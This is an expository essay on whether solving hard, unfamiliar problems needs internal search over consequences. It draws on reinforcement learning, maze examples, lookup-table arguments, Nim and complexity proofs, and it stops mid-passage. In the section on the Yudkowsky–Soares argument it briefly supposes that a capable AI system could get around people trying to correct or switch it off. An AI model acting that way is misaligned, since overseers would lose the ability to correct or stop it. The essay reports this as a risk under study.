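# Whether Solving Hard, Unfamiliar Tasks Requires Internal Search over Consequences

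## What counts as search over consequences, and what could replace it

A person, animal or program searches over consequences when it comes up with several possible actions, predicts what each would lead to, judges the predicted outcomes, and acts on that judgement. A chess player does this when considering three moves and working out the likely reply to each. A pianist playing a scale doesn't search, because practice has already fixed which finger comes next.

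Some AI safety researchers argue that stored responses like the pianist's can never be enough for hard, open-ended problems that a system has not met before. If they are right, any AI system that does well on such problems must choose actions by predicting their effects, whether or not its builders intended it to. Critics reply that a large enough stock of learned habits and rules of thumb might be enough, or that all the searching might have happened during training. The argument about search does not settle whether a system that predicts outcomes also wants any of them.

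### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how a system can learn to act from rewards. A situation (the technical word is "state") is everything about the present moment that bears on the choice. An action is something the agent can do in it. A world model predicts the next situation from the present one and an action. A policy is a function from situations to actions; it may be a simple table, or it may run a long computation before it returns an answer. A value function estimates how well things will go from a given situation onward. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, a review of how brains and machines store predictions, define the value of a situation s as the expected sum of future rewards r, with each step of delay shrinking a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

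V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

If γ is 0.9, food that arrives on the third step counts for 0.9², or 0.81, of food that arrives on the first.

In search over consequences, an agent proposes candidate actions, predicts their outcomes with a world model, evaluates those outcomes, and uses the evaluations to select an action. Methods that use a world model to choose actions are called model-based, while model-free methods rely on stored values and habits. A cached response is an action or answer that the agent learned earlier and recalls in response to the current situation, without predicting outcomes. A heuristic is a rule that takes little computation and usually picks a good action, also without predicting what the action will lead to.

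### One maze, five ways to the food

A rat has learned a maze with a junction one step from the start. From the junction, a left-hand corridor runs three steps to a west room, and a right-hand corridor runs three steps to an east room. A back passage of four steps joins the two rooms. The food has always been in the west room. Today an experimenter carries the rat to the east room, lets it eat there, and puts it back at the start. Which way should it turn at the junction?

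The puzzle simplifies simulations by Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*. They rebuilt psychologist Edward Tolman's mazes as grids and tested which algorithms chose correctly on the first attempt after the reward moved or a barrier blocked the usual path.

Suppose the rat has only a stored route. At the junction it looks up a single entry, "turn left", computes nothing else, and walks to an empty room. Storing a value for the left turn instead of an instruction would not help, because the value sums up past meals without recording where they came from. Russek and colleagues simulated an algorithm of this type and gave it one step of look-ahead, but it still learned nothing about the route from information that the reward was elsewhere. It would have had to find the path again by exploring.

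A heuristic does better. With the single stored rule "follow the smell of food", the rat only has to compute which opening smells stronger, so it turns right and eats. But the rule fails if a barrier closes the right-hand corridor just short of the east room. The only way to the food is then through the west room, and that route first leads away from the smell, so the rat walks up to the barrier and stays there.

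The rat might instead carry a learned map of distances. For every square it stores how much time it can expect to spend, soon, in each other square, given the way it usually moves. Researchers call this table the successor representation. If M(s, s′) is the entry for square s′ as seen from square s, and R(s′) is the reward at s′, then

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′), summed over all squares s′.

When the food moves, only R changes and M stays the same. If the only food is one piece worth 1 in the east room, the sum reduces to a single entry, M(s, east room). The rat compares this entry for the first squares on the right and left, finds the right one larger, and goes the correct way at once. This method also fails when there is a barrier. If the experimenter puts the rat beside the barrier and it discovers the dead end, it corrects the entries for that square only. The entries for squares nearer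 the junction still imply that the east room is a few steps away, and they change only after the rat walks down the corridor into the barrier more times. M also takes more storage than a table with one value per square, since a maze of 100 squares needs 10,000 entries instead of 100.

Imagined look-ahead needs a one-step world model, which records where each move leads from each square, plus a record of where the food is. At the junction, the rat runs the model forward. The right-hand path reaches food on the third step, worth 0.81. The left-hand path reaches an empty room after three steps and food on the seventh, worth 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, so the rat turns right. When the barrier goes up, the rat changes one entry in the model. The imagined right-hand path now ends at a wall, and the same computation sends the rat left. In the simulations, a fully model-based algorithm passed both tests.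 Russek and colleagues stress that this is a difference in kind, because no choice of learning rate or other setting let an algorithm that failed one of the tests pass it. But look-ahead gives wrong answers when its model is wrong, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of junctions. Ten junctions with three exits each make 59,049 routes.

Last, the rat can simply try things. It keeps an estimate for each turn and, after every step, moves the estimate for a square and action some fraction η of the way toward what it got:

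new estimate = old estimate + η × (reward + γ × best estimate at the next square − old estimate)

Trial and error needs no world model, and it eventually copes with both the moved food and the barrier. The rat still performs three of the four steps of search, since it proposes, evaluates and selects actions, but it observes the outcomes in the maze where a planner would have to predict them. *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a difference in access to the world. A planner has reversible access through its model, so it can restart from the same square any number of times. An agent learning in the world has irreversible access, so each trial begins wherever the last one ended. Trial and error therefore fails where mistakes do serious harm or where there is only one attempt.

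### Between searching and remembering

The learned map is hard to classify with a yes-or-no test for search. A rat that uses it proposes turns, evaluates them against the food's new location and selects one. But it predicts the result of each turn by looking up something it already learned from experience. Carvalho and colleagues describe such maps as cached answers to certain questions about the future, quick to consult but useless for any other question.

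Chess engines rely more on search, but they still use memory. A tree search expands sequences of moves and replies, but it usually cannot reach the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and applies a value function, often a learned one, to the positions there. A learned policy can also suggest which moves to expand first. Moerland and colleagues define planning as using a model to build a temporary solution for the situations at hand, and reinforcement learning as building a permanent solution for all situations. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, does both, so they classify it as model-based reinforcement learning.

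An engineer can also run a slow search on a great many positions, keep the answers, and train a network to produce them directly. This is amortised search, which does most of the computing in advance so that each later answer takes little. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, contrasts it with direct optimisation, which computes a fresh answer for each new situation. The essay points out that a searching chess program needs only the rules and a great deal of computing, whereas an amortised one would have to see millions of games. The amortised program's play in an unfamiliar position depends entirely on how well its network generalises from the solved cases. The essay predicts that this generalisation will break down far from the training data, and much of the dispute over unfamiliar problems is about how far from the data a problem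 must be before that happens.

### Selection and control

How well a system performs does not show which of these methods it uses. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* divides optimisers into two kinds for roughly this reason. A selection process can produce any option in its space, learn how good it is, and discard it; only the final output matters. An algorithm that tries out settings for a machine and keeps the best is doing selection. A control process gets only one path through the world, and every decision counts. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile. A thermostat is a simpler one, since it senses an error and corrects it without comparing options.

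The missile may well contain a world model that tracks the target and still steer by a fixed formula, so finding a world model inside a system does not show that the system searches. A chess program is a controller with a selection process inside. Its moves in the game are final, but before each one it examines and rejects many alternatives. It picks the best move according to its model, and the game then tests how good the model was. Demski adds that putting a search inside is the best known way to build a powerful controller. This is an observation about engineering practice, so it makes search a reasonable guess when a system performs very well but does not establish that the system searches.

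### Looking for search inside a network

Finding out whether a system searches, rather than guessing, requires examining its internals, and there the definitions of search start to fail. *Searching for Search*, another essay from Conjecture, begins with the definition in the paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which counts a system as an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. This fits hand-written algorithms well, since they generate candidates, score them and refine them. Looser definitions include too much. An image classifier also narrows a huge range of inputs down to one answer, layer by layer, and hardly anyone would call that search.

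People usually search over constraints rather than listing and scoring complete solutions. A chess player may look first for threats that any good plan must answer, and a traveller may choose a flight before planning the rest of the trip. A network that had learned to search this way might never represent a complete candidate plan, so an experimenter looking for one would wrongly report that there was no search. An experimenter using a probe, a small model trained to predict a given fact from a network's internal activations, could just as easily make the opposite mistake. The probe may seem to detect "king safety" when it is detecting the number of pieces on the board.

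Researchers who study language models have responded with narrower definitions that they can test. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require an internal representation of a future word that causes the model to produce both that word and a context that fits it. For example, a model about to write "accountant" should choose "an" over "a" because of the coming noun. Reading the future word off the activations is not enough, since a probe could also predict the output of a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6. This is a good test for a represented goal, but it does not show whether the model compared "accountant" with anything else. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, come closer to the proposing step because they also measure how much a model takes alternative valid continuations into account, but neither definition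 covers all four steps.

### Where the searching can happen

The philosopher Daniel Dennett arranged living things in a tower according to where they do their generating and testing. In the summary by Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees*, Darwinian creatures adapt only through mutation and natural selection, Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error during their lives, and Popperian creatures can run the trial internally without performing the action. For AI systems the list of places is longer:

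1. Training (or, for animals, evolution), which does its work before the problem arrives.
2. The activations within one forward pass, a single run of a network from input to output. The fixed number of layers caps how many steps can follow one another, and a layer cannot call itself again.
3. Repeated internal steps, in networks that send information through the same layers several times before answering.
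4. Written reasoning, the text a language model produces before its answer. Each word feeds into the next forward pass, so the cap on steps in a single pass no longer limits the whole computation.
5. External programs, such as a tree search that calls a network for its evaluations, or software that collects many candidate answers and keeps the best.
6. The world, where the agent acts and sees what happens.

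A search in any of these places need not be a search over the consequences of actions. Scientists search over hypotheses, and programs search over other programs or over proofs. They can test whether a program reproduces the given examples, or whether each line of a proof follows from earlier ones, without predicting what an action would do to the world. The distinction isn't sharp, since a prover that picks which lemma to attempt next is making a choice for its consequences, as proving that lemma may make the later problem easier. Still, a machine that finds a theorem by testing a million candidates is much better evidence for search in general than for search over consequences.

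### Three versions of the claim

"Hard, unfamiliar tasks require search" can mean at least three things. The weak version holds that a search happened somewhere, perhaps only in training. It is hard to see how a trained network could refute this unless training doesn't count as search, and *Searching for Search* reports that people disagree about whether it does. The middle version holds that a search must run while the system solves the problem, whether in its activations, its written reasoning, a program around it, or its interactions with the world. An amortised chess player that won from truly unfamiliar positions, choosing each move in one forward pass with no search hidden in its layers, would count against the middle version but not the weak one.

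The strong version requires the system to contain a general search that takes any goal as an input, instead of having the goal built in. The learned map of the maze accepts any room as its goal, but a single barrier makes it useless, so being easy to redirect within one familiar maze falls well short of general-purpose search.

All three versions depend on what "unfamiliar" means, and a task is unfamiliar only relative to past experience. The moved food is new to a rat that has always eaten in the west room, but a rat that has often found food in both rooms could remember a route to each, so its success would not be evidence of look-ahead. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet distinguishes generalisation to tasks that are new to the system from generalisation to tasks that are new to both the system and its developer. The distinction matters because a developer may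 have studied a kind of puzzle and written rules for it, in which case the program's success on puzzles it has never processed reflects the developer's work. No one can read through all the training data of a language model trained on a large part of the public internet, so a claim that a problem was new to the model usually rests on an estimate.

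## The argument that unfamiliar problems demand search

The best-known defenders of this argument are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In September 2021 Yudkowsky debated an early version of it in typed messages with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who was sceptical. Soares applied it to long projects in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), and in 2025 he and Yudkowsky presented it to general readers in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument matters to safety researchers because a system that is good at getting around obstacles might also get around people who try to correct it or switch it off. If every system that can solve hard new problems has this ability, developers cannot get the problem-solving without the risk.

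None of these texts sets the argument out in numbered steps. Together they amount to roughly this:

1. The world is complicated, so even a simple goal calls for different actions in a huge number of different circumstances.
2. No system can store the right action for every circumstance, and past cases do not contain the answer to an unfamiliar problem.
3. Long tasks bring surprises, so a system cannot work out the whole plan at the start.
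4. The only practical way to act well under these conditions is to predict what the available actions would lead to and choose among them.
5. Hard problems break up into many smaller ones, and training finds one search that serves for all of them sooner than it finds a separate method for each.
6. So a system that does well on hard, unfamiliar problems contains a general search that accepts any goal.

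The first four premises, if they hold, give the middle version of the claim. The strong version depends on the fifth.

### A rule for every circumstance

In the 2021 debate, Ngo suggested that following rules might come as naturally to a mind as pursuing outcomes. Yudkowsky asked in reply why a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. An official who understands the purpose of a regulation can handle cases it doesn't mention. A rulebook that did equally well would need an unmanageable number of entries of the form "if you observe this, do that". Ngo accepted this part of the argument.

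*The Road to Wanting*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book, illustrates the argument with two drivers, one who has memorised turns ("sharp left at the gas station") and one who has learned the street map. A town with 50 addresses has 2,450 trips between them, so the first driver needs 2,450 lists of turns, while the second needs one map and a way of finding routes on it.

This is a good argument against a literal table of answers, but few people who doubt the need for search have such a table in mind. A short rule can cover many cases that nobody has met before, as "follow the smell" did for the rat in the maze. Yudkowsky himself said that learned patterns can do a lot. He suggested that when a cat fails to catch a mouse, small parts of its brain change, and it later looks up the altered patterns without any obvious search. The patterns all help to catch mice because earlier successes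 and failures shaped them. This is amortised search, and it supports only the weak version. He added that people also search explicitly through imagined plans, which he considers part of why humans have spaceships and cats do not.

Ngo then asked why a planning system couldn't produce plans without being "consequentialist", meaning that it steers toward outcomes. Yudkowsky answered, "You're asking for nonwet water!" A plan is a path through time to some outcome, so on his view the steering is in the work itself and would still be there if a mindless time machine had produced the plan. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, also from the supplement, similarly defines intelligence by the work it does, much as an engine is anything that turns other forms of energy into motion. Yudkowsky's answer is fair, but it applies equally to a plan copied out of a manual, so we can't use it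 to determine whether the system that produced the plan did any searching, or when.

### Surprises along the way

Soares wrote his essay when language models still did badly at long projects. He claimed that this weakness and their apparent lack of desires were more or less the same fact. He used "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, to mean only that a system "keeps reorienting towards some target no matter what obstacle reality throws in its way", and made no claim about its internal states. *Resources for Chapter 3*, another page of the book's supplement, repeats the idea that AIs able to do sufficiently impressive things will tend to behave as though they want things.

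In a comment that readers quoted in the discussion under the essay, Soares argues that a complete plan that replaced someone doing biological experiments would need a branch for every way the results might turn out. If each of 20 experiments can come out in five ways, that is about 95 trillion branches. It is far more practical to have a reasoner pick each experiment after seeing the last result. This is the best argument for the middle version, because the information that settles the right action doesn't exist until the work has begun. One commenter objected that a system could just ask, at each point, which action would now be best. But answering that question normally requires a new search each time, so the commenter concedes that the search happens during the work.

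Reorienting doesn't always require search, though, as the heat-seeking missile shows. *The Road to Wanting* describes how the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a digger wasp leave a cricket at the mouth of her burrow and go in to inspect it. Each time Fabre pulled the cricket a few inches away, she dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, 40 times in all. Wasps of the same species in another colony took the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. The supplement concedes that these wasps may have had a higher-level rule about skipping steps. The behaviour Soares describes could therefore come from several layers of rules as well as from search, unless the obstacles are of a kind that none of the rules covers. Later in the essay, he finds it "a little hard to imagine" that a persistent long-term planner contains no strong optimisation, but behaviour alone doesn't establish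 this claim about the planner's internals.

Some evidence links adapting to obstacles with finishing long tasks. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) introduces simple tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability, and compares AI agents' scores on them with scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults to fix. Scores on an adaptability test based on developmental psychology correlated with SWE-bench scores at r = 0.95. However, stronger models tend to do better at most things, so the correlation doesn't show that adaptability produced the success, let alone that search produced the adaptability.

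Some of Soares's readers wanted a sharper test. In the discussion, one gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that blinded judges preferred to a random bookstore novel at least half the time. Another replied that the dispute was over whether an AI that wrote such novels would still be a mere tool, and that nobody had said how to measure that.

### Heuristics, steam engines and culture

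The most disputed claim is that search is the only practical way to handle new problems. Some researchers who study the insides of neural networks think that the networks do nearly all their computing with heuristics. Each heuristic is a small operation, such as looking up a fact or comparing two numbers, and its result feeds other heuristics in later layers. In some language models, for example, a neuron becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and many rough signals like this together determine the exact number. On this view, a network handles a new problem by combining old heuristics in a new way, and 1,000 heuristics can be combined three at a time in about 166 million ways.

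Supporters of the idea that networks rely on heuristics admit that any computation breaks down into small operations if there's no limit on how many are allowed. A network could therefore consist entirely of heuristics and still propose actions, predict their results and pick the best. Ruling out search would require examining what the heuristics in a particular network do together.

Defenders of search have replied by pointing to inventions such as the printing press and the steam engine. They argue that a bundle of heuristics could not build either one unless it first gained the right heuristics through a long process of trial and error like evolution. But people built steam engines without generations of selection for better steam engineers. Opponents credit these inventions to accumulated culture. On this account, individual humans may not be especially good at thinking ahead, and humans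 outdo other animals because language and imitation let them pool what many people have learned over centuries and across continents.

Culture probably explains where most of an inventor's knowledge comes from. But it is itself a slow search, since people try variations and copy the ones that work, so the weak version of the argument survives. Culture also explains the individual steps less well. James Watt inherited Thomas Newcomen's steam engine, saw that it wasted steam by cooling and reheating the same cylinder on every stroke, and in 1765 thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel. That looks like reasoning about consequences. Plenty of other improvements came from tinkering, where someone makes a change and watches what happens, but that is still a search done while working on the problem, in the workshop instead of the head. Because of culture, though, the step left for any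 one person can be quite small.

Since the 2025 book, part of the dispute has been about whether a system that only predicts needs to plan. The supplement argues that very good prediction does take planning. A physicist, for example, has to design experiments, and may find halfway through that the apparatus needs stronger magnets. The supplement adds that even choosing what to think about next takes some strategy. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, a response to the book, holds that AI's predictive abilities can grow a great deal without much improvement in steering, and that much of the recent progress in steering came from projects that aimed to improve it. If so, developers have some choice over how well their systems steer, but it remains open whether a predictor with weak steering could handle the hardest unfamiliar problems. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want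 Anything*, questions the human example, arguing that people's intuitions about intelligence come entirely from evolved minds.

Other critics argue that search may help least in the open-ended situations where it is supposed to matter most. A chess program can look many moves ahead because the rules fix what every move does, but in politics or business nobody can reliably predict what an action will lead to. This limits long plans, and mainly suggests looking a short way ahead, acting, and then looking again. It is only weak support for relying on stored responses, which can be just as wrong in a situation that nobody foresaw.

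### One search for every goal

Even if search is necessary, it could be narrow. A chess program, for example, searches millions of positions but can't plan a shopping trip. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, John Wentworth (2022) makes the most detailed case for a broader kind of search. He begins with jobs that a man he knew had done over a couple of years, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, setting moderation rules for a website and shipping books abroad before Christmas. The man did most of them only once, so he can't have had a practised routine for each.

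Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it. The process works mostly through constraints. For example, a traveller chooses a flight first, and someone with few free hours and a dozen grocery stores to choose from decides when to shop before deciding where. Each of these decisions rules out many plans at once.

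Such a process can also call itself. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento and another from Sacramento to Seattle. The same procedure can find both routes if it accepts a new start and destination, but a procedure with Seattle built in as the destination could not find the first. Recursion therefore favours a search that takes its goal as an input.

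To be fast enough, the search needs heuristics, and it can make its own by relaxing the problem: ignore most of the constraints, solve what is left, and use the solution as a guide to the full problem. In a maze, ignoring the walls leaves a straight line to the exit. The standard algorithm A* uses the length of that line to decide where to look next. It gives each square n the score

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

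where g(n) is the number of steps taken to reach the square and h(n) is the straight-line distance from there to the exit. A square four steps in and five from the exit scores 9. A square three steps in but ten from the exit scores 13, so A* explores the first one sooner. Taking walls away can never make the shortest route longer, so h never overestimates the remaining distance, and this is what guarantees that A* finds a shortest route. Wentworth adds that such heuristics depend on the surroundings more than on the goal. A person who is short of time does well to fix the time slot first, whether for a workout or a vacation.

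He expects training to find a process like this because one reusable procedure takes up less room than many special ones, and training favours compact solutions. He takes the claim about compactness from *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on the essay, gave a more direct reason. Agents in the real world often face situations for which they can't have memorised a response, and if failure is fatal, only those that can work one out survive.

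Ivan Vendrov, another commenter, had argued the opposite, that training will not select for search because search takes too much computation. The shortest program for a job is often very slow. Shuffling ten cards until they are in order, for example, needs only a short program, but it takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average. A network has a fixed amount of computation for each pass, so comparing options leaves less for making a better first guess. The first guess may also matter more. If one plan in a billion works, picking the best of ten random plans succeeds about once in 100 million attempts, so a system that compares ten plans and usually succeeds owes nearly all of its success to whatever generated them.

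Wentworth's essay partly changed Vendrov's mind. Vendrov wrote that general methods for producing heuristics are a strong reason to expect something like A* inside trained networks, despite the computation it requires. He still rejected the argument from compactness. He also pointed out that recursion favours search only in networks that can reuse their layers. A transformer, the design behind most language models, can't do this within a single pass, but written reasoning gets around that limit.

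Recursion is the best reason given in this debate for moving from the middle version to the strong one, but it isn't sufficient. A chess program that set itself subgoals would have to accept "capture the queen" as a goal, but not "find housing for 13 people". The argument works only if very different problems have a great deal in common. Yudkowsky compared them to red and blue cars, because nobody could train a system to drive red cars very well without also getting one that could drive blue cars. Ngo answered that people lump abilities together when they don't know the mechanisms behind them, and Yudkowsky agreed that someone who knew nothing of eyes and ears would tend to assume that any mind that can see can also hear. He also allowed that a system might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach with memorised shallow patterns and a very deep search, which would fit the middle version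 but not the strong one. Ngo has since moved some way toward Yudkowsky's view. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (2022), which Ngo wrote, predicts that trained policies will choose actions using internal representations of plans, outcomes and values, though such a policy could still be confined to a few kinds of problem.

Specialised search is also faster. The chess program Stockfish relies on heuristics for judging who is winning, which would be little help if its goal were to keep as many pawns as possible. A general search without such heuristics could lose badly to a specialised one. Wentworth's side replies that specialised systems are not the ones to worry about, because they won't cope with unfamiliar problems. But this reply assumes that coping with unfamiliar problems takes a general search, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

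The definition has a problem too. In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Oliver Sourbut noted that it seems to cover matrix inversion, a standard calculation used to find the line or curve closest to a set of data points. Matrix inversion finds the best answer to any problem of that type without comparing candidates. If a planner could work the same way, it would produce good plans for a wide range of goals without searching over consequences.

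## Whether stored answers or compact rules could cover unfamiliar problems

The argument for search starts from the claim that no system can store the right action for every circumstance. Even a five-by-five maze would need a very large table. The start can be any of the 25 cells and the goal any of the other 24, which makes 600 pairs. There are 40 places for a wall between neighbouring cells, and each can be open or closed, so there are 2⁴⁰ layouts, or about 1.1 trillion. A table that covers every pair in every layout needs 600 × 2⁴⁰ entries, about 6.6 × 10¹⁴.

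A search program for the same job takes about ten lines. It labels the goal 0, its open neighbours 1, their unlabelled open neighbours 2, and so on until it reaches the start. Stepping from the start to a neighbour with the next lower number each time then gives a shortest route.

Each entry in the table for this maze only has to hold the first step, which is one of four directions, so the whole table takes about 165 terabytes and would fit on a shelf of hard disks. But a ten-by-ten maze has 180 places for inner walls, and its table needs about 1.5 × 10⁵⁸ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. The ten-line program also solves the larger maze without changes.

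### Tables for talking and adding

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that gets through an hour of typed conversation using only a table of stored conversations, and concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Its programmers write out every hour-long conversation in which one side's replies make sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each later sentence from the judge, it does the same with the conversations that begin with everything typed so far.

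The machine looks through its recordings, but it never predicts what a reply would lead to. The programmers did the thinking in advance, including coming up with any clever pun the machine makes. So the machine is a counterexample to the middle version of the claim, which requires a search during the conversation, but not to the weak version. Block noted that the recordings could in principle arise by accident, and only then would there have been no search at all.

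A table of stored replies to every possible conversation would be impossibly large. Block started from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words and supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation uses about 100 sentences, so the table would have to record (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, conversations. Block's answer to the size objection was that his machine only had to be logically possible, because he was using it to attack a definition of intelligence. That is a fair answer in philosophy, but it gives no reason to think a real system could work this way.

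The computer scientist Hector Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, made the same point with arithmetic. He described a book for adding twenty ten-digit numbers by looking up the answer. The reader turns to the chapter for the first number, the section for the second, and so on through twenty levels to reach the sum. The book would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the universe, which Levesque put at about 10¹⁰⁰. Even if the book held 10²⁰ entries, which he considered the limit of what anyone could build, the chance that it contained the sum for a random list would be one in 10¹⁸⁰.

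How long a conversation could a table cover if it used all the space there is? Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, worked this out from physics. He assumed that speech carries about 5 bits per word at 200 words a minute, or 16.7 bits per second. If a store can hold N bits, the longest conversation it can cover is roughly

t = log₂(N) / 16.7 seconds

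Shieber calculated that a store with one bit in every Planck volume of the universe, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, could hold enough answers for a test of at most 37 seconds. Each doubling of the store adds only 0.06 seconds, so a universe ten times as wide would add 0.6 seconds. The limit fell to 27 seconds when Shieber also required that a signal be able to cross the store within the test. A store one mile in radius with a terabit in every cubic centimetre would cover less than six seconds.

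These calculations count every possible case equally, but real conversations are much more repetitive. Block suggested that a modest table plus a few tricks might do as well as most people, since people get bored and misread things. A table of common cases may well be enough for familiar problems, but it leaves out unfamiliar ones.

### Rules that replace the table

Levesque's second book for adding the same numbers is a pamphlet with a ten-by-ten table for adding two digits and instructions for carrying and for working through the columns from right to left. The reader consults this small table 600 times and gets the right answer for any of the 10²⁰⁰ lists. The reader never tries out a possible answer or predicts what an action would do. Because a table of all the answers would be impossibly large, the reader needs some method of calculation, but that method does not have to be search.

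Adding is not a choice between actions, so a game is a better test. In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of objects from one heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. With heaps of 7, 9 and 12 there are 28 possible first moves, and a player could look for the right one by working through the replies. There is a much quicker way. Write each heap as a binary number and count the 1s in each column:

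| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Number of 1s | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

A player wins by always leaving an even number of 1s in every column. Here only the 2s column has an odd number. Taking two objects from the heap of 7 leaves 5, which is 0101 in binary, and makes every column even. This is the only one of the 28 possible moves that wins. The opponent's next move changes the digits of one heap, so at least one column becomes odd, and the first player can always make the columns even again. The heaps keep shrinking until the first player takes the last object. The same calculation works for heaps of a million, without examining any of the opponent's possible replies.

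Mazes have a rule of this kind too. If every wall connects to the outer boundary, a walker who keeps one hand on the wall will eventually reach every part of the maze. The walker needs no map, memory of the route or predictions, but may take many more steps than necessary. In a 25-cell maze with no loops, the walker goes along each of the 24 passages at most twice, for a total of at most 48 steps. But reaching a goal right next to the start can take 47 steps if the walker sets off the wrong way.

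A rat that followed the wall, keeping it on its right, would also find the food in either room of the earlier maze. With the right-hand corridor blocked and the food in the east room, it would walk to the barrier, come back and go around through the west room, taking 11 steps from the junction where a planner takes 7. An experimenter who checked only whether the rat reached the food could therefore mistake wall following for planning, but counting the steps would distinguish them. The rule fails if the goal lies inside a ring of walls that doesn't touch the boundary, because the walker can go around the outer wall forever without getting in.

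These examples weaken the inference that a system must search because there are too many cases to store. They weaken the claim about unfamiliar problems less, because a rule helps only someone who knows it. The mathematician Charles Bouton published the rule for Nim in 1901, but a newcomer who has never heard of it has to start by thinking through small positions. From heaps of 1 and 2, for instance, the newcomer can take one object from the larger heap to leave two equal heaps, then copy each of the opponent's moves in the other heap. After working through enough positions, the newcomer may notice the pattern and stop searching.

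For such a newcomer, the middle version looks right at first and wrong later, although the game is the same. By contrast, a wall follower who learned the trick in a hedge maze can use it on the first visit to a building with the same kind of layout. How often this happens is an empirical question that depends on how many problems that look new share the structure of old ones.

### Problems without a quick exact rule

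Some games have been proven to have no quick rule like the one for Nim. One is a version of chess played on boards of any size, with more pieces as the board grows. The proof does not apply to ordinary chess, because its board is fixed. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that deciding who wins from a given position in the generalized game is EXPTIME-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve in exponential time. Any single program that plays this game perfectly must therefore take time that grows exponentially with the size of the board on the hardest positions.

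This rules out a short, fast and perfect rule, but search would also take exponential time, so a good player on a large board has to accept mistakes whatever the method. The theorem still allows a separate, fairly small network for each board size, if an enormous computation could be done beforehand to find it. It therefore leaves open whether training could do all the necessary computation in advance, a possibility the middle version rules out.

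Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, built a task that puts a similar difficulty into a single decision. The agent receives a logical formula made of clauses such as "a or b or not c" and has to set each letter to true or false so that every clause is true. Before it starts, it may give up and collect a reward of 0.5. If it tries, it gets 1 for success and nothing for failure. The world model is trivial, since each action sets one letter and the clauses are easy to check at the end. But to make the best first move, the agent has to know whether the formula has a solution.

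This problem, called 3-SAT, is NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for it would give fast methods for a huge class of other problems. Fifty letters can be set in about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ ways. Assuming a conjecture that most specialists accept, Feng and Zhong proved that no network with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable width can represent the optimal policy as the formulas grow.

Their task is a good example of a world with simple rules in which the right behaviour is very hard to store. But even a poor rule, such as always giving up, earns at least half of the best possible reward on every formula. A small change would also make the task much easier. If every clause had two terms instead of three, a well-known method would solve the task in time proportional to the length of the formula, without trying settings one after another. Someone looking at the two versions would find it hard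 to guess that their difficulty differs so much.

### When a simple world needs complicated behaviour

Feng and Zhong's result is part of a small body of research comparing how hard it is to represent a world model, an optimal policy and a value function. If the world model is often much simpler than the policy, a system with limited capacity does better to store the model and work out its actions as needed.

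Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave one of the clearest examples. The situation in their task is a number s between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. If H stands for how many steps ahead rewards still matter, the next number is

action 0: 2s, dropping any whole part

action 1: 2s + 2⁻ᴴ, dropping any whole part

The agent earns a reward of 1 whenever s is at least one half, and loses a small amount of reward whenever it chooses action 1. Each action's graph has at most three straight pieces, so the world model is very simple.

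In binary, doubling s moves all its digits one place to the left, and the agent earns the reward when the first digit after the point is 1. Action 1 also flips digit H + 1 as it moves into place H, which sometimes causes a carry into earlier digits. Suppose H is 4 and s is 0.10110. The fifth digit is 0, so action 1 changes the number to 0.0111. The new 1 in fourth place reaches the front three steps later and earns a reward. The best policy is therefore to choose action 1 exactly when digit H + 1 is 0.

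As s goes from 0 to 1, that digit switches back and forth, and the policy has 2ᴴ⁺¹ pieces. There are 32 of them when H is 4 and about 2.1 million when H is 20. Approximating doesn't help much. Dong and colleagues proved that any policy made of straight pieces that earns at least 92% of the best possible reward needs at least on the order of

eᶜᴴ / H

pieces, where c is a positive constant. A network with a fixed number of layers can produce that many pieces only if its width grows exponentially with H.

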